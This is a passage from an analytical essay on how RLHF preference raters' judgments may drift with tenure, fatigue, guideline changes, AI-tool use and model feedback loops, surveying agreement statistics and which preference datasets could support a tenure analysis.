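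Preference labeling differs a lot from sorting photographs in this respect, but much less from classroom observation. Observers have official scores to learn from, but those scores are also people's judgments, and the observers drifted anyway. I expect the older findings to carry over best to the preference comparisons that have a right answer, as some do when one response gets a date wrong.

Agreement also depends on how different the two responses are. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven undergraduates compared 60 pairs of AI-written short stories. One story in each pair came from a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem before answering, and the other came from a model without that training. The undergraduates answered six questions about each pair and could not call a tie. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement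 on the same scale as kappa, averaged only 0.07.

An earlier study using the same rubric had reported an alpha of about 0.72, but its stories differed much more in quality. Its readers also scored stories instead of comparing pairs, so the smaller differences in quality may not explain the whole drop in alpha. If they explain most of it, raters will see more pairs as models improve where a slight change in their standards changes their choice.

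### Long responses and a steady pace

A rater can save more time by skipping text in two long answers than by hurrying over one photograph. In the story study, a pair of stories came to about 900 words, and the fastest reader's median time was 108 seconds, which works out to 500 words a minute even if answering the six questions took no time. The researchers kept this reader's data because the reader was an English major and professional reader, and because leaving out any one person changed the overall results by only 2 to 4 points. That small change shows that the fast reader didn't distort the averages, but it doesn't show that the reader read both stories properly.

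Raters may also look for clues instead of reading closely. Gooding and colleagues gave experienced raters a tool that highlighted a chosen word wherever it appeared in an article and its summaries. Nouns made up 64 percent of the words they highlighted. Checking a summary for the right names and things is quick, but a summary can contain all of them and still misstate who did what. One rater highlighted 509 words and another none, although all six said in written feedback that the tool was useful. These results don't show whether raters rely more on shortcuts as their tenure grows.

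To check for fatigue, the story researchers plotted the time each reader spent on each pair, in the order the pairs were completed. They added a trend line and a rolling average, and judged the pace to be stable. In a survey afterwards, four of the seven readers reported no fatigue. Of the other three, one said fatigue would have changed their answers and two said "maybe".

A plot like this can catch a reader who starts to rush, but it can miss other kinds of drift:

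- A reader who skims every pair from the beginning has a flat line.
- A reader can take as long as before while giving more weight to mood and less to plot.
- Practice speeds people up and tiredness may slow them down, so the two can cancel out.
- The plot capped times at ten minutes, so a slow reading looks the same as an hour's interruption.

A typical reader also spent only about five hours on the work within a single week, so even a perfect plot couldn't show the effects of months of rating.

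A plot of raters' choices would be more useful than a timing plot. Zamaraeva and colleagues tracked their annotators' labels in order and so found that one annotator's rate jumped between batches, which a timing plot wouldn't have revealed.

If the story pairs came in random order, the researchers could make the same check by tracking how often each reader chose the reasoning model's story. But with only 60 pairs per reader, one reader's rate would have to change by about 25 percentage points between the first and second halves to be statistically significant. For all seven readers together, the threshold would be about 10 points.

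### When the screen or the question changes

The best direct evidence about experience in preference labeling comes from Gooding and colleagues, who tested a new screen with six raters at Google. The raters had judged summaries for at least six months. On their usual screen, they picked the best of five summaries, and the average kappa between them was 0.59. On the new screen, they chose as many of the best summaries as they liked and ranked them. Average kappa for the top choice was 0.46 overall and 0.52 over the last 100 annotations.

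Gooding and colleagues think that agreement rose as the raters got used to the new screen. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak, because kappa is imprecise with so few annotations. The drop from 0.59 is also hard to interpret, because the new task was harder as well as unfamiliar and the two screens showed different articles. Still, agreement fell even though these raters had six months of experience. On a graph of agreement against tenure, the effect of a switch like this could easily be mistaken for fatigue.

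In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 people on a graduate computer science course judge 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's data, with two people per pair. Each person rated the responses separately from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compared them directly.

Direct comparisons didn't clearly improve agreement. Weighted kappa between people was 0.40 for direct comparisons and 0.38 for preferences derived from each person's two ratings. This isn't surprising, because a rater's severity cancels out either way.

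The same person's answers matched across the two formats only 60 percent of the time. Most mismatches involved a tie in one format, and people reversed their preference in about 12 percent of cases. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the formats may measure different things. But nobody answered in the same format twice, so ordinary inconsistency, like that in the three-day retest for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, could account for much of the mismatch.

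### Responses that raters have helped to shape

Training a model on raters' choices can make a rater seem to have drifted when she hasn't. Suppose each extra unit of length adds 0.5 to the log-odds that the kettle rater chooses a response. At first, one response in each pair is typically two units longer than the other. If they are otherwise equal, she picks the longer one 73 percent of the time. The developer trains on such choices, and soon every response is long. The typical gap shrinks to 0.2 units, and she picks the longer response 52 percent of the time. Her preference for length is the same, but an analyst who counted only how often the longer response won would conclude that she had stopped caring about length.

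Her standard may also change if she reacts to bad answers becoming rarer the way people reacted to blue dots becoming rarer. Both effects are inferences. No public study seems to follow the same preference raters from one model to the next while repeating some of the old responses.

Essay marking can create a similar feedback loop. Teachers prepare students for what examiners reward, so essays may slowly adapt to their markers. The loop can be faster in RLHF because a developer can change its model several times during one contract.

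Similar responses can also hide drift. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that the responses of 21 language models all matched the same 41 percent of people's preferences. If neither response in a pair offers what a rater has come to want, her choice can't reveal the change. For Community Alignment, the researchers instructed a model to write several responses at once that reflected diverse values. A change in how a rater weighs criteria should be easier to see in choices between such responses.

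### Revised guidelines

Classic annotation projects also revise their guidelines, so this difference is one of degree. But a revision in RLHF can reverse labelers' priorities. According to OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, as quoted by Chalkidis, labelers prioritized helpfulness when labeling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations.

A conscientious labeler who did both jobs would have changed her criterion weights on purpose, and this would have shown up as inconsistency on a retest. If she had kept following the first rule out of habit, she would have looked stable while getting the evaluations wrong. We have direct evidence that the instructions differed, but we can only infer how well labelers adjusted.

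Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest looking for sudden shifts in the labels around events such as rubric updates. This would detect labelers who adapt immediately, but if old habits fade over several weeks, the update will produce a gradual trend that looks like ordinary drift.

### Familiarity with AI prose

Raters who compare chatbot answers all day learn how chatbots write. They may tire of stock phrases and tidy lists, or they may come to think that a good answer should have them. Nobody seems to have measured either effect in preference raters.

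The "rather than" study is the closest evidence. The annotator who reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase was the one whose rate of "annoying" labels stayed flat after the first fifth of the work, so people's impressions of how they have changed may not match how their labeling has changed. But these annotators were researchers reading academic papers, and their reactions may differ from those of people paid to compare chatbot answers.

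Raters also read AI prose outside work. Someone who starts rating in 2026 has probably read far more of it than someone starting in 2022 had. A comparison of newcomers with veterans could therefore show almost no difference, even if familiarity had changed everyone's judgments a great deal. To find the effect, an analyst would have to give today's newcomers the same pairs that newcomers judged years ago.

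### Help from AI tools

A rater who is short of time might ask a chatbot which response is better. There is no direct evidence here of how many raters do this, but the story study gives a rough idea of how it could affect the data. Its AI judge gave the reasoning model's story the higher total score in 59 of 60 pairs (98 percent), while readers preferred that story in 55 percent of their votes. If readers like these let such a judge make a fifth of their choices, the reasoning model's share would rise to 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 98, or about 64 percent. A developer might mistake that rise for a growing preference for reasoning models among its raters.

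Agreement checks would probably reward this behavior. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that language models tended to agree with each other more than people did, so two raters who consulted similar models would look unusually reliable. Asking raters to explain their choices, as the Community Alignment organizers did during training, is a better check, but raters can have a chatbot write the explanation too.

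Tool use could also cause sudden drift. If many raters consult the same chatbot, a new version could change all their labels in the same week. Classic annotators can use chatbots too, so this is more a difference between labeling today and labeling ten years ago than between RLHF and classic annotation.

### Which datasets would allow a tenure curve?

To measure how raters' judgments change with tenure, an analyst needs to know who made each judgment and in what order. Some classic datasets include this information. Mou and colleagues could follow workers through the photograph task because its raw data list each person's answers in order, with response times. By contrast, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* notes that the more widely used RLHF datasets lack the repeated items or the timing records needed to test whether raters are stable.

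Several preference datasets come closer. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes one, MultiPref, which has 10,461 response pairs with four judgments each. Its records identify the annotators and include the time they spent, how strongly they preferred a response, and separate preferences for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness.

| Dataset | What would help | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2022 comparisons | About 160,000 comparisons, most of them from 28 people | The dataset gives aggregated preferences, not each person's |
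| PRISM | Individual raters, some of whom scored the same exchange more than once | The repeats are few and mostly accidental |
| MultiPref | Rater identity, time spent, separate preferences for three qualities | A curve also needs the order of each person's work |
| Community Alignment | Thousands of individual raters, one model throughout | Half the raters made 67 comparisons or fewer |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 75 planned repeats after three days | 87 people with about nine judgments each |

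MultiPref would be the most informative about how raters weigh criteria, if the order in which they judged the pairs can be recovered. An analyst could compare each rater's early and late choices with those of others who judged the same pairs, so that a change in the pairs wouldn't be mistaken for a change in the rater. Using the separate preferences for each criterion, the analyst could also check whether a rater's overall choice came to depend more on, say, helpfulness than on truthfulness.

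One model wrote all the responses in Community Alignment, so the model didn't improve as raters gained experience. With thousands of raters, even a shift of two percentage points between their first ten and last ten comparisons should be detectable. However, raters started with set prompts and later wrote their own, so an analyst would have to use only the set prompts. Much of the early learning probably happened during the ten training tasks before the main work.

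The collection ran in two waves, in April–May and September–October 2025. If some people took part in both, their choices on the set prompts could show whether their standards changed over five months. Otherwise, the data cover a few hours of work per person.

Even a complete record of one project can understate a rater's experience. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that a vendor may move workers between preference ranking and labeling harmful content, though public sources don't show how often this happens. They add that testing directly whether distressing material shifts raters' preferences requires developers' private records.

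Those records could cover far more experience than the public datasets. If 28 people made most of the 160,000 comparisons in Anthropic's early data, they averaged at least 2,800 each, or more than 40 times the Community Alignment median.
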